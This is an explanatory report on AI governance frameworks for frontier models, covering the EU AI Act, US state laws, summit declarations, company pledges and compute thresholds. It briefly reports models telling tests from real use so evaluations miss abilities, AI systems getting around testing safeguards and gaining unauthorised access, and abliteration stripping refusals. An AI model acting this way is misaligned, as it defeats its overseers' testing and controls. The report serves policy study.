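# What AI governance frameworks agree on about safeguards for frontier AI systems

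## Frontier systems, safeguards and the documents that govern them

AI governance frameworks are laws, declarations, codes, company commitments and expert guidelines on how AI developers should manage the risks of their technology. Since 2023, governments, companies and expert bodies have written dozens of them for the most capable general-purpose models. Some issuers can enforce their rules, as the European Union can by fining a company a share of its worldwide revenue, while others, such as panels of scientists, can only advise. Many of these documents still describe much the same procedure for keeping a powerful model from causing severe harm.

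### Frontier systems, safeguards and release

A frontier system is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability, together with the tools and software it runs with. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. A model with a web browser and a place to run code can do things the model alone cannot. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, therefore counts agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human help) and robots built on such models as frontier AI. It sets no fixed threshold for size or computing power, because what counts as frontier changes as the technology advances.

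Legislators mostly chose a quantity of training computation instead, because a company can check that for itself. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a yearly review of its definitions. The reviewers must aim for tests that a company can apply before training starts and that outsiders can verify. A definition based on capability does badly on both criteria, but it would cover a dangerous model trained with little computation.

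A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model. Developers train models to refuse requests for help with weapons. They also add filters, usually smaller programs that read questions and answers and block the dangerous ones. A developer can restrict some abilities to vetted customers, monitor accounts for signs of misuse, and protect the weights against theft. Theft is especially worrying because a thief can switch off the filters and train away the refusals.

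A model is released when people outside the company can use it. The laws of California, New York and Illinois use the word "deploy", which covers letting any third party use, change or copy a model, or build it into other software. Lending the model to an outside laboratory for testing does not count as deployment.

Before release, a developer can delay, retrain or shelve a model, losing mostly its own time and money. After release, people find uses that nobody tested, other businesses build products on the model, and some of the harm from a mistake falls on people who had no say in the release. If the developer has published the weights for download, nobody can recall the copies.

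The law requires companies to report on a model's risks around the time of release, but the deadline varies by jurisdiction. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the main statutes and found that a company following the European rules sends its report to the regulator before the model goes on the market, while a company under the American state laws may publish its report on the day of release. The European regulator therefore has at least a chance to read the report before release. The state laws also extend the same review to a company's extensive in-house use of a model.

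### The sequence most frameworks share

In the common procedure, the developer assesses the model, compares the result with a threshold, adds safeguards, decides whether to proceed, and monitors the model once it is in use.

SB 53 sets out most of this in its list of what a large developer's safety policy must cover. (A safety policy is the company's own published document on how it manages severe risks.) The list includes thresholds for dangerous capabilities, mitigations that depend on the assessments, a review of both as part of the decision to deploy, and a response to safety incidents. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, repeat the list almost word for word. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, the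 "EU Code" for short, reaches the same place in a different vocabulary. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) summarises it as identifying systemic risks, analysing them, judging whether they are acceptable, mitigating them and monitoring the model on the market. ("Systemic risk" is the AI Act's term for large-scale harm specific to the most capable models.)

Suppose a company has just trained a model that turns out to be unusually good at biology.

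Testers first need to know how much the model would help someone make a dangerous pathogen. They question it on laboratory technique and give it harmless tasks that resemble the forbidden ones. They may also run a trial that compares novices using the model with novices using only the internet. Ideally, they also test a version that doesn't refuse requests, because refusals hide what the model can do and a determined user may find a way around them. The EU Code provides for access to such a version where this is compatible with security, and recommends that evaluators get at least twenty business days before release.

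Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use, so assessments could miss dangerous abilities.

The company then compares the results with the threshold in its safety policy, which was written before anyone saw them. That threshold might be "meaningful help to a person with basic scientific training in making a known biological weapon". The novices with the model did somewhat better, but the trial was small and the company's own biologists disagree about what it means, so nobody can show whether the model has crossed the threshold. The EU Code deals with this uncertainty by requiring signatories to include safety margins for abilities that surface later, tests that draw out less than the model can do, and safeguards that users might circumvent. The company therefore treats the threshold as crossed.

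Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

The company now trains the model to refuse the relevant requests, adds a filter for biology questions, limits the full version to researchers whose identity and employer it has checked, and tightens security around the weights. Then it tests again, this time with people whose job is to break the protections. If the result is unacceptable, the EU Code requires the company to apply mitigations and return to identifying risks.

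Suppose that after two rounds the testers can still get past the filter, but only with many hours of expert effort. Under both the EU Code and the state laws, the company initially decides whether that is good enough. A signatory of the EU Code may proceed only if it has judged the risks acceptable by criteria it set and justified in advance. The state laws have no such condition, but they require a large developer to describe how it reviews its safeguards before release and then to follow that description.

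Suppose a company releases a model, and three weeks later a user posts a trick that defeats its filter. The company should be looking for such tricks through user reports, rewards for people who find flaws, and searches of social media and code repositories, all of which the EU Code lists. It can patch the filter, narrow access or withdraw the model, and it has to reassess whether its earlier judgement holds. Qiao and colleagues recommend keeping rollback and shutdown available from the start for harms that would be widespread and hard to reverse.

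### Four kinds of document

The binding laws are few and recent. The EU's AI Act dates from June 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. The European Commission has been able to investigate and fine providers only since August 2, 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026 according to the National Law Review, postponed other parts of the Act but not these provisions. While the amendment was still a proposal, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that the delay concerned high-risk applications and left the powers over general-purpose models unchanged.

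Three US states have passed laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025. She signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Illinois followed on July 6, 2026 with a law containing what Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls the first mandate for independent audits. That law also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its safety policy and audit duties don't apply until a year later.

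The future of the state laws is uncertain. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, September 2026) describes a draft federal bill that would override these laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. The state laws stand unless Congress or a court displaces them.

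Two Asian laws belong in the same group. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, requires developers of models above a computing threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. The Korean government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines. China's interim measures on generative AI, which have applied since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for services offered to the public that could sway opinion or mobilise people. They mainly regulate what a service outputs and set no threshold for dangerous capabilities, so they fit the five-step sequence only loosely.

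The second group consists of declarations between states. The best known are the Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and the Seoul Declaration of May 2024. The G7 countries also issued a code of conduct for developers in October 2023, as part of the Hiroshima Process.

At the Seoul summit, companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments ("Seoul Commitments"), which have 20 signatories by CSIS's count. Many have also published their own safety policies, and Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that issued or updated one in 2025.

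The last group consists of expert and cross-sector documents. "Cross-sector" here means written jointly by people from government, industry, academia or civil society. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel, and companies and civil society groups reviewed the drafts. The World Internet Conference report lists contributors from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Cambridge, the British Standards Institution and the French non-profit SaferAI.

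Such lists are some evidence of broad agreement, but both reports carry disclaimers that they do not represent the views of the people or countries involved. The groups behind the reports also overlap. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, for example, worked on both. Their shared recommendations are therefore weaker evidence of agreement than if two separate groups had reached them independently.

| Framework | Issuer | Date | Legal force, December 2026 | Whom it binds |
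|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Laws, and a code tied to one** | | | | |
| EU AI Act | European Parliament and Council | June 2024 | Binding; enforceable for general-purpose models since August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties for the most capable |
| EU Code | Independent experts, for the European Commission | July 2025 | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | Companies that sign |
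| California SB 53 | State legislature | September 2025 | Binding since January 2026 | Frontier developers; most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| New York RAISE Act | State legislature | December 2025, final text March 2026 | Binding from January 2027 | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
| Illinois SB 315 | State legislature | July 2026 | Binding from January 2027; safety policies and audits from January 2028 | As in California |
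| Korea's AI Basic Act | National Assembly | Passed December 2024 | Binding since January 2026; grace period on fines | AI businesses active in Korea; safety duties above a computing limit |
| China's interim measures on generative AI | Cyberspace Administration and six other agencies | July 2023 | Binding since August 2023 | Providers of generative AI services to the public in mainland China |
| **Declarations between states** | | | | |
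| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | November 2023 | Political statement | Nobody in law |
| Hiroshima Process code of conduct | G7 | October 2023 | Voluntary guidance | Nobody in law |
| Seoul Declaration | 10 countries and the EU | May 2024 | Political statement | Nobody in law |
| **Company commitments** | | | | |
| Seoul Commitments | 20 companies | May 2024 | Voluntary pledge | Signatories, by their word only |
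| Safety policies | Individual companies | From 2023 | Voluntary in origin; enforceable against large developers under state laws | The company that wrote it |
| **Expert and cross-sector documents** | | | | |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Bengio and colleagues | February 2026 | None | Nobody |
| *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* | Qiao and colleagues | November 2026 | None | Nobody |

### Law, code and pledge

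The difference in legal force would have become clear if, for example, the company with the biology model had released it without doing the assessment.

Under the AI Act, the Commission could demand documents, obtain access to the model, order corrective measures and impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. However, Lawfare cites a study by the group Pour Demain that found the projected staff and budget of the Commission's AI Office inadequate for the work ahead and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising these models by 2030.

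The EU Code works differently, since no company has to sign it. IDPC's *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator, describes it as a voluntary tool that independent experts prepared with many stakeholders. It translates the Act's general duties into specific measures. For signatories, the European Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the EU Code, which spares them some paperwork and uncertainty. A signatory that ignored it would lose these benefits and still have to comply with the Act. Companies that decline to sign, such as Meta, have the same legal duties and must show by other adequate means that they meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Safety and Security chapter, and the European Commission says that most of the relevant providers are following the EU Code.

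The Seoul Commitments are pledges that no regulator enforces, so a company that broke them would face criticism, perhaps from the governments that hosted the signing, but no penalty. CSIS ranks the commitments among the lightest of the nine frameworks it compared, and thinks they were probably shaped by negotiation with the companies before the summit.

The California and New York legislatures both found that the major developers were already publishing safety policies voluntarily, but that the information was uneven. They therefore required large developers to publish such policies and made each company's own policy enforceable against it. A developer that breaks its published policy can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation in California, and in New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue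 for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, and a negligible share for the largest developers.

A second weakness is that the state enforces commitments that the developer writes and can change. For a material change, the developer only has to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Under the statutes, a developer could raise its threshold for dangerous biological capabilities, explain why, and still comply. The laws do prevent a developer from changing its policy without disclosing it, or from claiming to follow a policy it has dropped.

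### What a legitimate process means here

All of these documents leave hard decisions to somebody, and people who dislike a decision may still accept it if they think it was reached properly. The frameworks have no agreed term for this. As a working definition, this report calls a process legitimate if an accountable body makes decisions under public rules, gives reasons for them, and is open to challenge by others. This definition combines features that recur in the texts, but no statute contains it.

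Public rules are the easiest to find, since the state laws require large developers to publish their safety policies. For accountability, New York has created an office within its Department of Financial Services that must report every year to the governor and legislative leaders. Companies must give reasons when they change their policies or redact part of a published document. Developers can also challenge penalties, because New York's attorney general must go to court to recover the main ones, and the new office must give notice and a hearing before it penalises a developer for operating without a current disclosure statement.

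Those procedures protect the company against the state, but the public has weaker rights to challenge a company's decisions. Members of the public can report a safety incident to the New York office, but the RAISE Act gives them no right to sue over a violation, and the incident reports that companies file are exempt from the state's public records law. A company can therefore follow published rules and publish its reasons for releasing a model, while the people the release might harm have no formal way to contest it beforehand.

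## What governments and companies have jointly declared

Governments and companies have issued about a dozen joint texts on frontier AI since late 2023. Hardly any create legal duties, so they matter mainly as evidence of which safeguards a government or company will publicly accept. This evidence is imperfect, because a government may decline to join a declaration if it rejects the safeguards, dislikes the forum, or thinks the text is too weak.

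### The early summits

The first AI Safety Summit met at Bletchley Park, England, on November 1 and 2, 2023. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments recognised that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They gave developers a particular responsibility for safety, to be met mainly through testing and evaluation, and encouraged them to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. The governments also planned risk-based policies, better tools for safety testing and more public-sector expertise, though Computer Weekly noted that they left room for national differences. The declaration does not cover who should check a developer's tests or what should happen if the results are bad.

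The Bletchley Declaration is important because of who signed it. Infosecurity Magazine's *28 Countries Sign Bletchley Declaration on Responsible Development of AI* lists the United States, the United Kingdom and China among the 28 countries, and the EU also signed. No later declaration devoted to the safety of frontier models has been signed by all four.

Two days before the summit, the G7 countries and the EU published the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, which is much more specific. Its eleven actions include testing models before and during deployment with both internal and independent external methods, watching for misuse after release, sharing information about incidents, publishing capabilities and limitations, and securing model weights against outsiders and disloyal staff. China is not in the G7 and had no part in the code.

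The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, added a reporting scheme to the code in February 2025. Companies answer a common questionnaire on how they identify risks, test models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Readers can now compare the companies' answers, but the scheme includes no inspection to confirm them.

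At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration. The next day, 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement. The United States and the United Kingdom were among the signatories, but China was not. The ministers went further than the Bletchley Declaration in describing the risks they feared. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, they agreed that severe risks could come from models that can help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, or that can evade human oversight.

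The ministers also agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risk, which would have let governments jointly declare when a model had become too dangerous. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* noted that the statement lacked specifics. No later declaration has supplied the missing numbers or descriptions.

### The Seoul Commitments

Under the Seoul Commitments, companies agreed to set the thresholds themselves. Each signatory promised to assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, define the level at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how it would keep its models below that level. It promised to halt any model whose risks it could not bring below its threshold. It also promised to publish a safety policy before the next summit, in February 2025, and to describe how outsiders such as governments and academics take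 part in its assessments.

Under the commitments, each company sets its own risk thresholds and should "consider" external evaluations as appropriate, so it can comply without ever giving an outside evaluator access to a model. The companies promised to follow a procedure and produce a document, which is easier to agree on than a level of risk.

Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. Eleven of the twenty are American, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Three are Chinese: Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI. The others come from France, Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Chinese companies joined American ones in a safety pledge at the summit, although China's government did not sign the summit's declarations. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which build some of China's strongest models, are not among the signatories.

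The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, shifted its focus away from severe risk. More than 60 signatories, including China and the EU, endorsed its statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The two countries disagreed about how much governments should do. JD Vance, the US vice president, used his speech there to warn against excessive regulation. A British spokesperson, quoted in HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, complained that the statement had too little practical clarity on global governance and did not address the harder questions about national security.

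### New Delhi, Geneva and Shanghai

The New Delhi summit of February 2026 brought the large powers back together. More than 80 countries, including the United States, China and the United Kingdom, endorsed its declaration, as did the EU. Most of the declaration's seven themes concern subjects that are easier to agree on: access to AI, skills, energy, science and economic growth. Under the theme of trust, governments call for AI that is secure, trustworthy and robust, and point to voluntary industry measures and a shared collection of tools and benchmarks. The declaration contains no request for developers to test models for dangerous capabilities, admit outside evaluators or report incidents.

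The United States signed the declaration but still rejects global governance of AI, as Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, said at the same summit. The two positions are compatible because the declaration consists of voluntary initiatives.

Several leading companies also pledged in New Delhi to share aggregated data on how people use AI and to improve the evaluation of models in more languages and cultural settings. These pledges could help governments understand the technology, but they are not safeguards against severe harms such as the one in the pathogen example above.

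Separately, in August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments and others can discuss the panel's findings. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel's preliminary report came out in July 2026, and the first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva the same month. The panel's mandate requires its reports to be relevant to policy but not prescriptive, and excludes military uses. The panel can therefore assess the evidence on a risk but cannot recommend that companies test for it, and the Dialogue has no power to make rules.

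Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025, and a founding agreement followed in July 2026. China initially said the organisation would promote joint innovation, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries in access to AI, and coordinate governance. It did not list inspecting frontier developers among the organisation's tasks.

The Shanghai meeting of July 2026 also produced a chair's statement, which is the host's own summary and needs no signatures. It is therefore evidence of what China wants, not of what its guests accepted. China had already set out much of its position in an action plan issued in Shanghai a year earlier. The plan supports a system for testing and evaluating AI risks, stricter management of riskier systems, and sharing information about threats and emergencies. These measures overlap in substance with a good part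 of the Hiroshima code, which China never joined.

### The September call

The demands became sharper in September 2026, when Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a one-page appeal ahead of a UN Security Council meeting on AI (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The leaders write that capable AI systems have recently got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems.

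They want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They also want UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold (a stated level of ability at which stronger safeguards apply).

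This is the most demanding text that any group of governments has signed on frontier models, but it has gaps. The leaders direct their demand for mandatory testing at companies, though only a legislature or regulator can make testing mandatory. They set no thresholds and name no body to decide when a model has crossed one. They ask UN members only to "explore" the new institution, which members could do for years without creating it.

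Reports differ on how many countries signed. The Finnish list from the launch on September 21 has 22 names, but two are Finland's president and prime minister, and another is Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, which leaves 20 countries. The Finnish-language announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), also gives 20.

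The call stayed open for endorsement, and one more country had joined by the next day. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported 21 countries and the Commission. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) has the same figure in its headline, but the article's web address has 22. The best count is therefore 20 countries at launch and 21 on September 22, plus the Commission both times. The figure of 22 probably comes from counting names, or from counting the Commission as a country.

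Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates were among the signatories. Stanciuc lists the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India as absent. The governments best placed to impose the testing were therefore missing, because the companies behind the strongest models are American and Chinese, and Google DeepMind is headquartered in London.

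The Commission is an exception because it can already enforce the AI Act's evaluation duties against American companies that sell in the EU. By signing, it mostly endorsed powers it already had in Europe.

### The Paris Declaration

Seven weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron convened about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. The meeting produced a text that governments and companies signed together. The full version is in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The declaration cites the Hiroshima Process, the Seoul Commitments and the September call as groundwork.

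Developers make a new promise to build in a way of halting any model "within their control", even while it is still in training or used only inside the company. Earlier joint texts concentrated on models available to the public. The extension fills a gap, because an agent running inside a company may have access to the company's code and computers long before any customer sees it. The words "within their control" exclude copies that others have downloaded.

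The promise on outside evaluation is much weaker. Developers will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that allows no outside testing today could argue that its existing arrangements satisfy this. Elsewhere in the text, all signatories commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. This commitment is worded more firmly, but it has no effect in a country whose authorities have neither set nor recognised such standards.

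A separate paragraph covers open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change. In it, developers acknowledge the risk from people who remove safeguards, including by "abliteration", which edits a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests. They want to address this risk while keeping the benefits of openness for research and safety, but they promise no particular remedy. The signatories include Mistral, Hugging Face and Black Forest Labs, which all publish or host downloadable models, so even an acknowledgement has some value.

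The signatories see value in a common classification of incidents and in timely sharing of information about serious cyber incidents and failures of control. They will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Policy makers also commit to secure channels for whistleblowers. All parties agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to build a public repository for them. The repository is probably the easiest of the commitments to check, because anyone can see whether it exists.

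The text and list of signatories of the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) both changed within about a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's copy lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. The Dutch copy lists those six plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Canadian copy also lists ten companies, one of which, Japan's Sakana AI, is missing from the Dutch copy.

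The wording also differs between copies. In the Canadian copy, the signatories want quick results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch copy and the host's version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), add "verification" to that list. Verification means checking that others are keeping their promises, and rivals need it to rely on one another's pledges. None of the copies includes a procedure for it.

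Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the declaration, but Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China did not. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, did take part in the discussions. France, Finland and the Netherlands signed, but no EU institution did. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the declaration is too weak, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. The objection is fair, because companies still set their own thresholds two and a half years after ministers in Seoul agreed to work on common ones.

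### The Dumfries House Principles

The latest text comes from an initiative by King Charles III, who met AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private talks on international affairs, then developed ten principles in confidential discussions and published them on December 4.

*Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026), in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman, reproduces the principles' ten headings. Several concern AI's benefits for work, education and human progress. The principles closest to safeguards are that "prudence at the frontier is common sense", that power should not be unaccountable, that human accountability must hold "where stakes are ultimate", and that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design. None of the headings mentions tests, evaluators, incident reports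 or a regulator. *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, adds that developers must also address unintended consequences, including "potential existential risks".

The omission of specific safeguards from the Dumfries House Principles is deliberate. According to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), the principles are meant to describe human values and limits against which people can judge their choices, rather than to prescribe a regulatory system.

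News reports have made the companies' involvement sound firmer than it was. The New Statesman reported in its headline that technology leaders had agreed to the principles. The Ditchley Foundation lists participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among those who contributed, and quotes a welcoming statement from OpenAI. Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, notes that the principles have no list of signatories and no enforcement mechanism. The companies that contributed have therefore made no promise that others could hold them to.

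The process also falls well short of the working definition of legitimacy given earlier, because the drafting was confidential and no accountable body backs the result. Even so, the principles brought in Google DeepMind and Nvidia, which are missing from the Paris Declaration.

### Who signed what

The table compares the main texts and shows the September call as it stood on September 22, 2026. A dash means a text has no government signatories. The table omits the Shanghai chair's statement because nobody signs a chair's statement, and the agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization because it founds an institution instead of listing safeguards.

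| Text | US | China | EU | UK | Testing | Outside evaluation | Incident reporting | New international body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hiroshima code, 2023 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Encouraged | No | No |
| Seoul Commitments, 2024 | – | – | – | – | Yes | To be considered | No | No |
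| Paris summit statement, 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 2026 | No | No | Commission | No | Yes, mandatory | Yes | Yes | To be explored |
| Paris Declaration, 2026 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Where appropriate | Yes | Only a possible cooperation mechanism |
| Dumfries House Principles, 2026 | – | – | – | – | No | No | No | No |

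### How much of this is consensus

Bletchley and New Delhi are the only two of these texts that the United States, China, the EU and the United Kingdom all signed. In them, the four agreed that AI should be safe and trustworthy and, in Bletchley, that frontier developers have a special responsibility to test and evaluate their models. This agreement is partly historical, because the Biden administration signed for the United States at Bletchley and Seoul, and the Trump administration has since declined to sign any joint text that asks for a specific safeguard.

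Support for outside evaluation and incident reporting is broad but uneven. The EU and the United Kingdom have signed texts that call for both, as did the United States in 2023. China has signed none, though in its own action plan it favours testing and exchanging information about threats. It may be absent as much because of the forums as because of the content, since the G7 excludes it and the Seoul and 2026 Paris texts came from groups of mostly American allies. In Paris, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted what the US government would not sign, which suggests that the government was not refusing only to protect its companies.

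Mandatory testing before release and an international institution able to verify compliance have much narrower support. Apart from the Commission, the governments that signed the September call host none of the most advanced AI companies. Such a government has little to lose by asking for strict rules, because the delays and lost sales would mostly fall on firms elsewhere. Its signature is therefore weaker evidence of willingness to regulate than an American or Chinese signature would be.

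On the other hand, these countries would suffer from a catastrophe as much as any other, yet they have almost no say over the models that might cause it. An international body is one of the few ways they could gain a say. Their interest explains why they make the demand but is little evidence for or against its soundness.

The two leading powers, the United States and China, already use domestic controls over which models reach the public. The United States rejects an international authority above those controls. China supports international institutions, including one it founded, but has not accepted one that would inspect its developers. This disagreement is harder to settle than one about whether models need testing, because each government would have to let foreigners examine a technology it regards as strategic.

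Like the expert reports, the texts are not independent of one another. The Paris Declaration builds on three of the earlier texts, and SaferAI, which worked on both reports, is among the civil society groups on Canada's list for Paris.

The British government will soon try to bring in the missing powers. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on November 30 that he wants to use the UK's presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to negotiate a global agreement on AI, according to ABC News. World leaders would ratify it at the Manchester summit in November 2027. The United States, China and the EU are also G20 members. If the agreement included independent evaluation or verification, it would go further than anything they and the UK have signed together.

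## When safeguards are required: covered models, harms and capability thresholds

There are no shared international thresholds, so when a developer must add safeguards depends on where it does business and on its own safety policy. Safeguards are usually required only if a law covers the model, the feared harm is listed, and the model is capable enough to make that harm noticeably more likely. A dangerous model may therefore be exempt if it doesn't meet all three conditions.

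### Which models the laws cover

Most legislators chose to set thresholds by training computation, the total number of additions and multiplications used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations (a one followed by 25 zeros). California, New York and Illinois set their threshold at 10²⁶, ten times higher.

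Reaching the EU figure only creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching it, and can argue at the same time that its model does not pose such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the figure, for example because of its test results or its number of business users. A lighter tier starts at 10²³ operations. According to CSIS, providers in this tier need only technical documentation and a copyright policy.

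The state laws add a test of company size. A company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer" and must publish a report on each new frontier model by its release. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety policy and following it, apply only to a "large" frontier developer. According to the National Law Review, a developer is large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. This spares small firms paperwork, but revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a start-up funded by investors could train the world's most capable model and have only the lighter duties.

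California's regulators cannot extend SB 53 to smaller models. According to CSIS, an early draft would have let the attorney general propose covering less wealthy developers, with each change requiring a new law, but legislators dropped the idea. Michigan's pending bill, H.B. 4668, bases its thresholds on spending instead of the number of computing operations. It would cover a developer that spent over $5 million on computing for a model and over $100 million on all its models in the previous 12 months. CSIS thinks the drafters had DeepSeek-R1 in mind, a strong Chinese model that reportedly cost only $6 million to train.

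SB 53's total includes the computation used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change by the developer. (Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples, and reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers.) Suppose a company uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations for the original run and 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. The total is 9 × 10²⁵, which is below the 10²⁶ threshold. If the company uses another 2 × 10²⁵ for an update six months later, the total reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶, and the updated version is a frontier model although the original was not.

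The EU also counts the computation a developer uses to generate synthetic training data. This matters for distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a large model's answers. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models by name, but CSIS notes that the final text does not. A small model that gained most of its capabilities from a larger one could therefore stay under the American threshold.

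The rules also differ for a company that modifies another company's model. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, it generally takes on a provider's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the computation used to train the original. SB 53 sets no such fraction. Its text could be read as adding all of the original model's training computation to the modifying company's total, and that reading would make a company that did only modest fine-tuning a frontier developer.

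| | EU AI Act | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Above 10²⁵ operations, as a presumption | Above 10²⁶ operations |
| Company size | No revenue test | Fuller duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Smaller models | The Commission can designate them | Only a change in the law can add them |

### Claude and the 10²⁶ line

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and in many cases considerably fewer. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites a clarification from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that this figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the original run. These models therefore fall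 below the threshold even under California's broad way of counting.

A hypothetical Claude model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations would be well above the threshold in Europe, so Anthropic, which signed the EU Code, would have to put it through a full assessment before selling it there. Under California's SB 53, the same model would not count as a frontier model, so Anthropic would not have to publish a transparency report on it or cover it in the safety policy the law requires.

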